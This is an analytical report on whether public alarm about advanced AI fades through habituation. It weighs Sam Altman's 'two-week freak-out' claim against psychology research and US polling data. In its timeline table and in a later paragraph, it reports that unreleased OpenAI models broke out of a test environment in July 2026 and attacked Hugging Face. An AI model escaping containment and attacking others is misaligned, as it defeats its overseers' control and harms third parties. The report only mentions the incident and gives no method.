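# Public and expert reactions to near-human-level AI: fear, habituation and the shift toward commercial adoption

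## What counts as alarm, habituation and adoption

In January 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that GPT-4 had set off a two-week freak-out in which people expected it to change everything. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Ivison's *Different views* quotes Altman as saying that ten months later the question had become "Why is it so slow?" He expected a similar reaction to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In an interview with The Economist on 17 January, alongside Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, he said that when AGI comes "the world will freak out for two weeks". According to VentureBeat, he expected humans to then go back to doing human things.

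Worries about AI range from lost jobs and false information to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. People with these worries are nonetheless using AI more. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI. In the same poll, 51% had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% eleven months earlier. Altman's theory fits this growth in use well, but it fits the widespread concern less clearly.

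In support of his claim, he said in the Davos session that Whiting (2024) summarises in *Davos 2024* that use had "demystified" AI, and that releasing models step by step gives society time to get used to them and institutions time to work out rules. He also expected AGI to arrive as one more in a run of yearly improvements, not as a sudden break. But he was speaking on stage about a product he sells, and he offered no data. Nor was he consistent that week, since the next day he told another panel that stress and tension would rise as the world got closer to AGI, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Episode Less "Nerve-Wracking" Than Race To Build 'AGI'* (2024). The two statements are compatible if tension builds before AGI and collapses soon after it, but a theory that loose is consistent with almost any public mood.

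### Where "near-human-level" begins

Near-human-level AI is AI that matches skilled people on many intellectual tasks but not all. This definition is hard to apply because it doesn't specify which people or which tasks.

Humans differ by schooling, culture and access to tools, so saying a machine performs "at the level of a human" gives no fixed reference point. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this that the phrase is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. Definitions also differ on which tasks a system must perform and how well. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Surveys of experts often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which must carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*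 (2026) lists both alongside a far stricter standard, under which a system must match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A system could match a typical human in most professions long before it met this stricter standard.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to replace the argument over what counts as AGI with a measurement. It adapts psychological tests made for humans to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Performance was very uneven across areas, strong on tasks that rely on knowledge and very poor at storing long-term memories. One person may therefore correctly report that a model outclasses them, while another correctly reports that the same model fails at something a child can do.

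*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to this yardstick on the grounds that human cognition is not general. An older objection, from the AI researcher François Chollet, is that test scores measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data and which does not imply a general ability to reason; *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that dispute. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes *human-like* from *human-level*, since a machine can think as well as people do by quite different means, or work in a human-like way and do worse. This distinction probably matters for public reactions, because a chatbot that talks like a person can unsettle someone well before it can do that person's job.

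In September 2026 the disagreement centred on one model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on the 3rd. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a little later closed the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". OpenAI's launch page made no such declaration (Goldstuck, *AI is now superior to humans*). Days before the launch, Altman had called AGI something like "an irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* (Formosa Deportiva). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9% with software tailored to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the neutral version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, told people not to take even a perfect score as proof of AGI (Live Science's *OpenAI claims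 we've entered the AGI era* covers the dispute).

This makes the forecast about AGI hard to test, because nobody can say when the two weeks start. In a December 2025 interview reported by Windows Central, Altman himself proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". If so, it came without a freak-out, and the first half of his prediction failed. If AGI came with Astra, the two weeks ended in mid-September 2026, but alarm was still high at the end of that month, as much because of the summer's events as because of Astra. It makes more sense to ask whether the pattern holds from one release to the next, because the release dates are certain.

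### Attention, concern and behaviour

"Freak out" combines attention and stated concern, which researchers measure separately. Attention is how much people, news outlets or institutions notice and discuss a matter, whatever they think of it. Stated concern is the worry that people report in surveys. Alarm means that both are high at once. Behavior, such as using a chatbot, canceling a subscription, changing careers or joining a protest, is separate from both, and "going back to human things" seems to refer to behavior.

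A hypothetical accountant read everything she could find about AI risk in the spring of 2023. By 2026 she has stopped, because the articles upset her and contained no advice on what to do. She tells a pollster that she is very concerned, more so than three years ago, yet she drafts her letters with a chatbot every morning. Her attention to AI risk has fallen, while her stated concern and her use of AI have both risen. An observer who saw only her reading habits would conclude that she had calmed down, and might take her for an enthusiast after seeing only her chatbot account.

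People who worry about AI and use it anyway are not rare. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes reading a researcher's warning about extinction and then, perhaps within the hour, asking a chatbot to draft an email. It cites a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Those two percentages cannot be used to work out how many people gave both answers. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from the research organisation NORC comes closer, because it breaks down people's expectations by how often they use AI. Among people who used AI every day in their personal lives, 31% expected it to make American society worse over the next 20 years, which is a milder concern than extinction.

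*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. A person can consistently hold both views, because the first concerns the current product and the second concerns its successors. Using the product is therefore little evidence of whether someone holds the second view.

Reports of stated concern also need to specify what people are concerned about. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people worried that it might make their own job obsolete. A headline that people are "worried about AI" could rest on either number. In the same poll, 65% said they opposed an AI data centre in their community. This is stated concern, whereas turning up at a planning meeting to stop one would be behaviour.

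Adoption is regular use of AI by people or firms, whether or not they trust it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly, so counting everyone who has ever tried it would make adoption look nearly three times as high. In the same poll, 58% had little or no trust in AI.

Habituation is the weakening of a response when the same stimulus is repeated without consequence. (The opposite, a response that strengthens after something intense or harmful, is sensitisation.) People easily mistake a shifting baseline, a change in what they count as normal, for habituation. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that after some initial shock most people are used to digital intelligence, and that they pass quickly from amazement at a well-written paragraph to wondering when AI will write a novel. That may well be true, but it describes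 fading wonder, as does the complaint that GPT-4 was slow. Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* describes a faster shift, in which people on Instagram greeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 like a moon landing on 1 September 2026 and two days later called Astra the watershed. None of these people had necessarily become less afraid, since someone can find this year's model dull and the one after next frightening.

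### What would confirm or refute the claim

Altman's claim therefore contains separate predictions, and some could hold while others fail. The prediction about attention is that news coverage and searches jump at a release and fall back to roughly their old level within weeks. "Two weeks" is surely a figure of speech, and a fall over two months would still support the claim. Attention that stayed high, or that rose again with no new product to explain it, would be evidence against it.

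His claim about concern would be supported if the same people worried less some weeks after a release than they did at the height of the reaction, and if the next comparable release worried them less. If worry settles at a higher level after each release, he is wrong about concern, even if the headlines disappear when he predicts.

His claim about behaviour holds only if people, companies and governments carry on much as before. Rising adoption fits that claim, but lasting changes in direction, such as new laws, halted training runs or people refusing to use the products, do not.

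A drop in worry would not be enough to establish habituation, because people may instead have heard good evidence that a system is safe, or they may have given up. Nor would it show that the danger is low, as Altman has more or less granted. In the interview behind Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready*, he said that people and societies adapt far better than anyone thinks, but that the absence of a "really scary giant risk" so far does not mean there never will be one.

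### Why the type of survey matters

Most opinion polls on AI are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster puts the same question to a new sample each time. A panel study questions the same people each time. (Pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of volunteers or recruits, but drawing a new sample from such a pool still gives a cross-section.) Both designs can track the average of a population. But habituation happens to individuals, and only a panel study lets a researcher compare a person's answer today with the same person's answer last year.

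Quinnipiac's published percentages don't show how many people changed their minds about AI. In April 2025, 44% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in March 2026, 55% of a new sample did. The rise could mean that 11 in every 100 people became more pessimistic and nobody else changed their mind. It could equally mean that 20 of the original 44 grew used to AI and stopped worrying, while 31 of the other 56 started. The total would still be 55 (44 − 20 + 31), but almost half of the people who were worried at the start would have calmed down.

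Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem, because people move between the groups. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who told NORC that they had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. The November users therefore include many people who were not users in April, and these newcomers may account for any change in the group's average opinion. People drop out of panels, and being asked repeatedly about a danger may itself change how someone thinks about it, but a good panel can still show whether individuals changed their minds, which cross-sections cannot.

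### Releases and events, 2019–2026

| Date | Release or event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI announced a text-writing model and at first held back the full version |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI opened its chatbot to the public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 and the pause letter | OpenAI released GPT-4; an open letter called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful |
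| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, introduced a new frontier model, that is, one of the most capable of its time |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face incident | Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI released the model that its president linked to the arrival of AGI |

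Two months before GPT-4 came out, Altman tried to lower expectations by saying that people were "begging to be disappointed" and would be, according to OODA Loop. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face attack, he claimed the arrival of the singularity, a supposed point at which machine progress outruns human control. Fortune (2026) compared that claim with his earlier description of a gradual change that becomes routine. It also quoted an analyst, Brian Jackson, who thought that the singularity had not arrived and that the attack was not proof of an independent intelligence.

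NORC finished its last survey round in November 2025 and Quinnipiac finished its interviews on 23 March 2026, so their figures describe opinion before the Hugging Face attack and Astra.

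## How repeated exposure weakens a reaction, and when it returns

Altman's two-week freak-out resembles habituation, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory since the early twentieth century. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, by Davis and Egger, introduces habituation with the example of a cat that turns its head towards the sound of a bell. If the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less and less. If a mouse runs past before the next ring, the cat may turn to the bell again.

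The mouse shows that the cat could hear the bell all along. This matters because *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) does not count a decline as habituation if it comes from tired senses or muscles. The paper also updates a 1966 list of habituation's regular features. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes all ten, and several bear on public reactions to AI. The response recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while. With each further round of repetition and recovery, the response declines faster or further. Weak stimuli lose their effect fastest, and very intense ones may not lose it at all. The decline is also partly specific to the stimulus, so a cat that ignores the bell may still jump at a buzzer.

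If public reactions followed the same rules, people who had stopped noticing new chatbots would notice one again after a year without new releases, though probably for a shorter time than before. Faded alarm could also return without any new danger.

The cat's renewed response to the bell is dishabituation. A strong response to a *new* stimulus is called response recovery. According to *The mechanism of dishabituation*, both should appear if a decline really is habituation. In the case of AI, fright at agents that break into a company's servers would be response recovery. If the break-in also made people uneasy again about the chatbot they use for recipes, that would be dishabituation.

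Psychologists agree far more on these features than on their cause. In the model that Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues favour, a stimulus has less effect the more active its memory trace already is. Each presentation activates part of the trace, and that part then takes a long time to become available again. In one of their simulations, a second presentation 32 time steps after the first produces a peak about half as high. Over longer periods, the surroundings can also weaken the reaction, because an animal that has often heard a noise in one place comes to expect it there. People who expect every OpenAI launch to astonish them may react less for the same reason.

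The spacing of exposures also affects how much a reaction weakens. Reactions fall most steeply during a series of noises in quick succession, but Davis and Egger describe experiments in which widely spaced noises left the larger decline when researchers later tested all the animals at the same interval. By analogy, a burst of AI releases could weaken people's reactions for a month but change them little over a year.

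Most of this work measured reflexes, such as a rat's startle at a loud noise, which last a fraction of a second. Worry about AI involves beliefs and arguments and can last for years. The laboratory findings suggest what to look for in public opinion, but they are not evidence about it.

### When repetition strengthens a reaction

In *Habituation*, Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed that repeating a stimulus triggers two independent processes, habituation and sensitisation, which together produce the visible response. Mild stimuli mostly cause habituation, while intense ones also cause sensitisation. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* notes that in some animals a gentle touch leads to habituation and a forceful one to sensitisation.

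Only the net effect of habituation and sensitisation is visible, so both may be strong even when a response holds steady. Sensitisation may also wear off sooner than habituation, so a response can rise at first and later fall below its starting point. A month of public anger after a serious AI incident would therefore be compatible with Altman's theory if calm returned, but anger that lasted or spread would count against it.

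Sensitisation can spread from a stimulus to its setting. Rats that hear very loud noises in one place freeze when researchers later return them to it, and they startle more strongly there. Davis and Egger describe this as fear of the place. Similarly, an accident at one company might make the public distrust the whole AI industry.

### Dread, familiarity and false alarms

Research on risk perception offers a rough equivalent of loudness for news about a technology. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised this research in *Perception of risk* (1987) and placed hazards on two dimensions. "Dread risk" is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. "Unknown risk", or unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects.

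*Rating the Risks*, an earlier report from the same research programme, asked experts and three groups of lay people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power the riskiest, while experts thought it much less risky. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused per year. Lay ratings followed deaths only loosely, but dread, lethality and the raters' own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted the students' and League members' ratings almost perfectly.

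People rated nuclear power at or near the worst extreme on every undesirable characteristic. They found X-rays, which also involve radiation, more familiar and dreaded them less. AI could resemble both. A chatbot that drafts letters is closer to X-rays because it is familiar and people mostly choose to use it, while a future system beyond human control is closer to nuclear power. After years of using chatbots, people could stop finding them strange and still dread such a system.

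*Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) notes in its review of this literature that the public and the media are very likely to discuss hazards that rank high on both dimensions. Slovic also argued that an accident with a dreaded and poorly understood technology can cause alarm far beyond its direct damage, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. By that reasoning, the Hugging Face attack could frighten people it didn't harm.

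People tend to rate more useful technologies as safer, across examples from genetically modified food to nuclear energy, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). People could therefore become calmer about AI because they find it helpful, without any habituation.

Familiarity can also produce liking. In experiments published in 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people invented words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some of them up to 25 times. People rated the items they had seen most often more favourably, which Zajonc called the mere exposure effect. This goes further than habituation because the reaction becomes positive rather than just weakening. But his items were harmless, and people had no strong feelings about them beforehand.

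Warnings that come to nothing can also weaken fear. In experiments that Shlomo Breznitz described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), volunteers expected a painful electric shock, learned that the experimenter had cancelled it, and showed less fear at the next warning. He called the warnings' loss of credibility the false-alarm effect.

The history of AI warnings could well produce the same effect. No disaster followed when OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2, or when AI companies ignored the 2023 call for a pause. These warnings may not have been false alarms, because many concerned later systems, and a year without disaster from GPT-4 is little evidence about those. People may still discount the next warning. If they do so because earlier warnings seemed false, they should also report less trust in the people who issue them, whereas habituation can weaken a reaction without any loss of trust.

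Another possibility is that warnings of extinction never provoked a strong reaction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story relates to their own lives. They cite evidence that concern rises when messages are instead about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, weak interest in extinction stories does not show that an earlier, stronger reaction has faded.

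### Whether one worry pushes out another

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry about only so much, so a new threat reduces their concern about older ones. Earlier research found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change, and COVID-19 was a much bigger test of the hypothesis.

In June 2020, during lockdown, people in the United Kingdom were talking about climate change much less than in April 2019 but took it almost as seriously. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people at both times. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. Meanwhile, the share of British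 tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

This panel study lost a third of its original sample before the second survey, and climate protests and the Australian wildfires between the surveys may have kept concern up. But the pattern also appeared in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China, where attention to climate change fell as worry about COVID-19 rose, while worry about climate change did not fall.

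Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found more support for the hypothesis. There were fewer tweets about climate change when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths. However, tweets measure attention, so this result is consistent with Evensen and colleagues' if attention is limited but worry is not.

A related claim in debates about AI is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, the experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants remained highly concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings about the future. The experiments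 could not reproduce years of competition for news space, but they do not support the idea that worrying about one AI risk leaves people less concerned about another.

If a war or a recession pushes AI out of the headlines, people will probably still say they are worried about it when a pollster asks.

### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

The "AI effect", a form of shifting baseline, is the tendency to stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's summary: "AI is anything that has not been done yet." In the interview it covers, Altman said that GPT-4 or the still unreleased GPT-5 would have seemed like AGI to many people ten years earlier, but that people now saw "a nice little chatbot". The AI effect only concerns what people call intelligent,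 so someone can deny that a system is intelligent and still fear that it will take their job.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how long people's baseline for normal weather takes to shift. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week. They compared temperatures with the 1981–1990 average for the same county and week of the year. Temperatures had since changed a lot in some places and seasons and hardly at all in others, so the researchers could compare people who faced equally unusual temperatures but differed in how much recent experience they had of them. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and fixed differences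 between counties.

People tweeted more about the weather when cold weather was unusually cold or when hot, humid weather was unusually hot. But after a county had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer prompted extra tweets. The reaction to heat seemed to fade even faster, although those estimates were less precise. People appeared to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on the period two to four years earlier.

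People stopped commenting on extreme temperatures but still minded them. Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted by scoring the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

The researchers then applied this shifting baseline to high-emissions climate projections. In these projections, the country warmed greatly over the century, but on average 26% of years were still cooler than people would have expected.

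The study measured mood on Twitter, so it does not show whether worry about climate change persisted. Moore and colleagues also caution that people may find storms, floods and wildfires harder to get used to than changes in average temperature. If the same is true of AI, people may get used to steadily improving chatbots more easily than to an attack by AI agents, which is more like a flood. The study's five years is also much longer than Altman's two weeks.

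### A small model of surprise

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Let C be the capability of AI in arbitrary units and N the level of capability that people count as normal. The strength of the reaction is the gap between them, G = C − N. Each quarter, normal closes a fraction *a* of the gap, while new growth in capability, *g*, widens it again:

G next quarter = (1 − *a*) × G this quarter + *g*

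Suppose *a* is 0.5 and capability jumps once, by 10. The reaction is 10 in the first quarter, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. For the reaction to halve every two weeks, as Altman's phrase might suggest, *a* would have to be about 0.99.

If capability grows by 2 every quarter, the reaction rises from 2 to 3 to 3.5 and levels off at 4. At that point, what counts as normal rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2 per quarter, as fast as capability. In general, the reaction levels off at *g*/*a*, the growth in capability per quarter divided by the adjustment rate. After five years capability has risen by 40, but the reaction is still about 4. If progress then stops, the reaction halves every quarter even though AI is more capable than ever. In this model, alarm therefore depends on how far capability exceeds what people are used to, not on the level of capability itself.

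The lasting reaction depends heavily on how fast people adjust. If they got used to AI about as slowly as they get used to weather, with a tenth of the initial reaction remaining after five years, *a* would be about 0.11, and the same growth of 2 would produce a lasting gap of about 18.

If growth increases by 1 every quarter, from 2 to 3 to 4 and so on, the gap never levels off. It eventually widens by 2 per quarter, so alarm would keep rising even without a disaster.

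People may also learn to expect progress. If they raise what they consider normal by 2 in advance each quarter, as well as closing half the gap, growth of 2 produces no lasting reaction. Growth of 1 produces a gap of −2, which amounts to disappointment. This could explain how people went from alarm at GPT-4 to complaints that progress was slow.

The model omits actual harm. An AI system that destroyed people's livelihoods would alarm them even if they had predicted its capability perfectly. The model also omits sensitisation, in which one frightening event increases the reaction to the next. And it treats every surprise as alarming, although many people react with delight to a surprisingly good AI system.

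### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Polls | News | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The same people worry less after each comparable release, and partly recover their worry after a quiet period | Coverage peaks lower with each comparable release | People carry on as before |
| Sensitisation | Worry rises after a harmful event and may spread to AI in general | Minor incidents get more coverage than they did before the event | Some people cut back or avoid AI |
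| Dread and unfamiliarity | Worry about everyday tools falls, while worry about losing control persists | Coverage concentrates on incidents that suggest loss of control | Everyday use grows despite the dread |
| Mere exposure | People like AI tools more the more often they encounter them | Coverage of familiar tools becomes warmer | Use grows with familiarity |
| Finite pool of worry | Worry about AI falls when another threat grows | AI coverage falls during other crises | No clear prediction |
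| Finite pool of attention | Worry about AI holds steady, but fewer people raise the subject unprompted | AI coverage falls during other crises | No clear prediction |
| False-alarm effect | Trust in the people who give warnings falls | New warnings get less space or more sceptical treatment | People ignore advice to be careful |
| Shifting baseline, including the AI effect | Fewer people find a given ability impressive or call it intelligent | Coverage follows the size of the surprise | People take once-astonishing features for granted |

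A decline in news coverage is weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms, because it is consistent with most of them. News coverage also follows its own patterns, including the issue-attention cycle and moral panics. Growth in use is hardly better evidence, since people may use a tool because it saves time or because their employer requires it, whether or not regular use makes them less afraid.

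Polls can distinguish more of the mechanisms, especially if the same people answer several questions. Someone who has habituated should report less worry even when no other crisis is drawing their attention. If false alarms weakened the reaction, trust in the people giving the warnings should also fall. If only the baseline has moved, worry should not fall at all.

Sensitisation is easiest to detect when similar minor incidents happen before and after a major one. If people react more strongly to the second minor incident, the major one may have sensitised them. If they react less strongly, they may have become habituated or stopped believing the warnings.

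## What repeated opinion polls show

Three American pollsters have each asked the public a general question about AI in more than one year. Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's results back to 2021. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest figures, and its *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* gives the 2024 figure. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

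| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Bentley-Gallup: more harm than good | Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | – |
| 2024 | 51% | 31% | – |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 44% |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 55% |

Nearly all the change in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread and GPT-4 came out. The share of adults who were mainly concerned rose by 14 points, while the share who felt both equally fell by 10 and the mainly excited share fell by 5. Most of the newly worried had probably been ambivalent rather than enthusiastic. The mainly concerned share has since stayed between 50% and 52% through three more years of new models, though it should have drifted back towards 37% if Altman were right about concern. The mainly excited share has not recovered either. It was 18% in 2021 and 9%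 in 2026.

In the Bentley-Gallup polls, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Mareike Möhlmann, a professor of computer information systems quoted by Bentley University on the 2025 results, thought that "increased exposure and use seem to be fostering greater trust". In 2026 trust fell to 27%, and the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good was almost back to its level at the start of the series.

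### Which changes are larger than chance

Pew's rise from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026 could easily be noise. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* drew on 5,023 adults in June 2025, and the 2026 survey had 3,488. For two simple random samples of those sizes, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone) is

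√(0.50 × 0.50 / 5,023 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 3,488) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

The rise of 2 points is about 1.8 standard errors, below the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require to call a change statistically significant. If opinion had not moved, polls would show a change at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

That calculation makes the rise look more certain than it is, because Pew's samples are not simple random ones. Pew gives some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the estimates less precise (the design effect). For June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of ±1.8 points, where a simple random sample would have had ±1.7. For a February 2026 survey with 5,119 respondents, about as many as in June 2025, Pew gives ±1.6 instead of ±1.4. With these margins, the standard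 error of the difference grows to about 1.2 points and the rise shrinks to 1.6 standard errors. Rounding adds more doubt, since the unrounded figures behind 50% and 52% could differ by anything from 1 to 3 points.

The rise from 37% to 52% is very unlikely to be due to sampling error. Even if Pew's 2021 sample had been as small as the one in 2026, a 15-point difference would be more than 11 standard errors.

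Chance cannot explain the swings in the other two series either. The *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey 2025 Report* (Bentley University and Gallup, 2025) gives margins of error, including design effects, of ±1.8 points for 2023, ±2.1 for 2024 and ±2.8 for 2025. The 9-point fall after 2023 is therefore about six standard errors. The 8-point rebound in 2026 is about four standard errors, assuming that year's sample of 3,270 (Gallup, 2026) was about as precise as 2025's. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is also more than four standard errors.

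A poll's margin of error doesn't account for differences between the people who answer and those who don't. After refusals and dropouts, only about 3% of the people Pew tries to recruit answer a given survey. If the other 97% feel differently about AI, every year's figure is off. The trend should be less affected than the individual figures, provided that the same sorts of people are missing each time.

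### Why Pew's figure held steady while Gallup's fell and rebounded

Pew asks how people feel about the increased use of AI, while Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good. Someone who had watched ChatGPT for a year without seeing much damage could move from "more harm" to "equal amounts" and still dislike the prospect of more AI. This would lower Gallup's figure without changing Pew's. It would also be a reasonable response to evidence, so habituation isn't needed to explain it.

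The answer options also affect the results. Gallup's middle option, "equal amounts," drew 50% of adults in 2023 and 57% in 2025, while Pew's has drawn 36% to 38% since 2023. When Gallup's "more harm" share fell by 9 points in 2024, the "equal amounts" share rose by 6, so opinion moved more toward neutrality than enthusiasm.

Quinnipiac offers no middle option, so people with mixed feelings must pick a side or decline to answer. Between its two polls, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. Up to 7 points of the 11-point rise in pessimism could have come from people who had no opinion before. The lack of a middle option also explains how Quinnipiac could find 55% expecting more harm in March 2026 when Gallup found 39% two months later.

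The polls also began at different times. Gallup first asked its question in May 2023, about two months after GPT-4's release and the open letter calling for a pause. Its 40% result may have been a temporary high, in which case the fall to 31% is the best evidence in any of these polls that public alarm faded. But Gallup did not ask the question before ChatGPT's release, so nobody can tell whether 31% was a return to normal or still well above it.

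Differences in sampling probably explain less. Pew and Gallup both survey standing panels recruited at random, while Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers. Some panel members will have answered in several years, but the published series give only totals.

Not every repeated question showed people calming down after 2023. In a survey summarised in the Center for Data Innovation's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024), the share of Americans who said they were worried about AI rose from 32% in 2023 to 37% in 2024, and the share who were scared rose from 19% to 23%. Curiosity fell slightly. Asking people which emotions they feel evidently measures something different from asking them to weigh harm against good.

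These series can show whether alarm persisted from one survey to the next, and in Pew's case a good deal of it did. None of them can test the "two weeks" literally, since a yearly poll would miss a panic that began in October and ended in November.

### Young adults and everyone else

Pew's national figure stayed flat, but opinion moved in opposite directions in different age groups. The table gives the share of each Pew age group that was more concerned than excited, and the share of Gallup's youngest group that saw more harm than good.

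| Age group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Pew, 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Pew, 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Pew, 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| Bentley-Gallup, 18–29 | – | – | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Every age group in Pew's series became much more concerned between 2022 and 2023. Concern then roughly levelled off among people aged 30 to 49 and those over 65, and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Among adults under 30, it rose by another 13 points, despite a small dip in 2024.

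Gallup found the same climb among young adults, with the same dip, but no leveling off among older adults after 2023. It attributes most of the 2024 improvement to people over 30, while younger people's views hardly changed. In 2026 negative views increased in every age group, but most among the young. The share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

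The people in these age groups change each year. Everyone who was 25 to 29 in 2021 has since left Pew's youngest group, and people who were 13 to 17 then have replaced them, so some of the rise since 2021 could come from worried teenagers reaching adulthood. But between 2024 and 2026 only about a sixth of the group turned over (two of its twelve years of age), while concern rose by 16 points. Many young adults must have changed their minds, because turnover alone could produce that rise only if nearly all the newcomers were mainly concerned and almost none of the people they replaced were.

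The same reasoning applies to the fall among people aged 50 to 64. About a fifth of that group turned over between 2023 and 2026, as people from the younger, somewhat less worried group moved in. This might account for 2 or 3 of the 12 points. The rest seems to be people in late middle age becoming less worried, which is the closest any of these series comes to showing habituation. The reason isn't clear from Pew's figures. These people may have grown used to AI, found it useful, or concluded that they would retire before it affected them.

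### Jobs

All three pollsters also ask about employment, and worry about jobs has not faded. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, 75% of adults in both 2023 and 2024 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, even though the share who saw more harm than good in AI fell by 9 points between those years. The share expecting fewer jobs was 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026.

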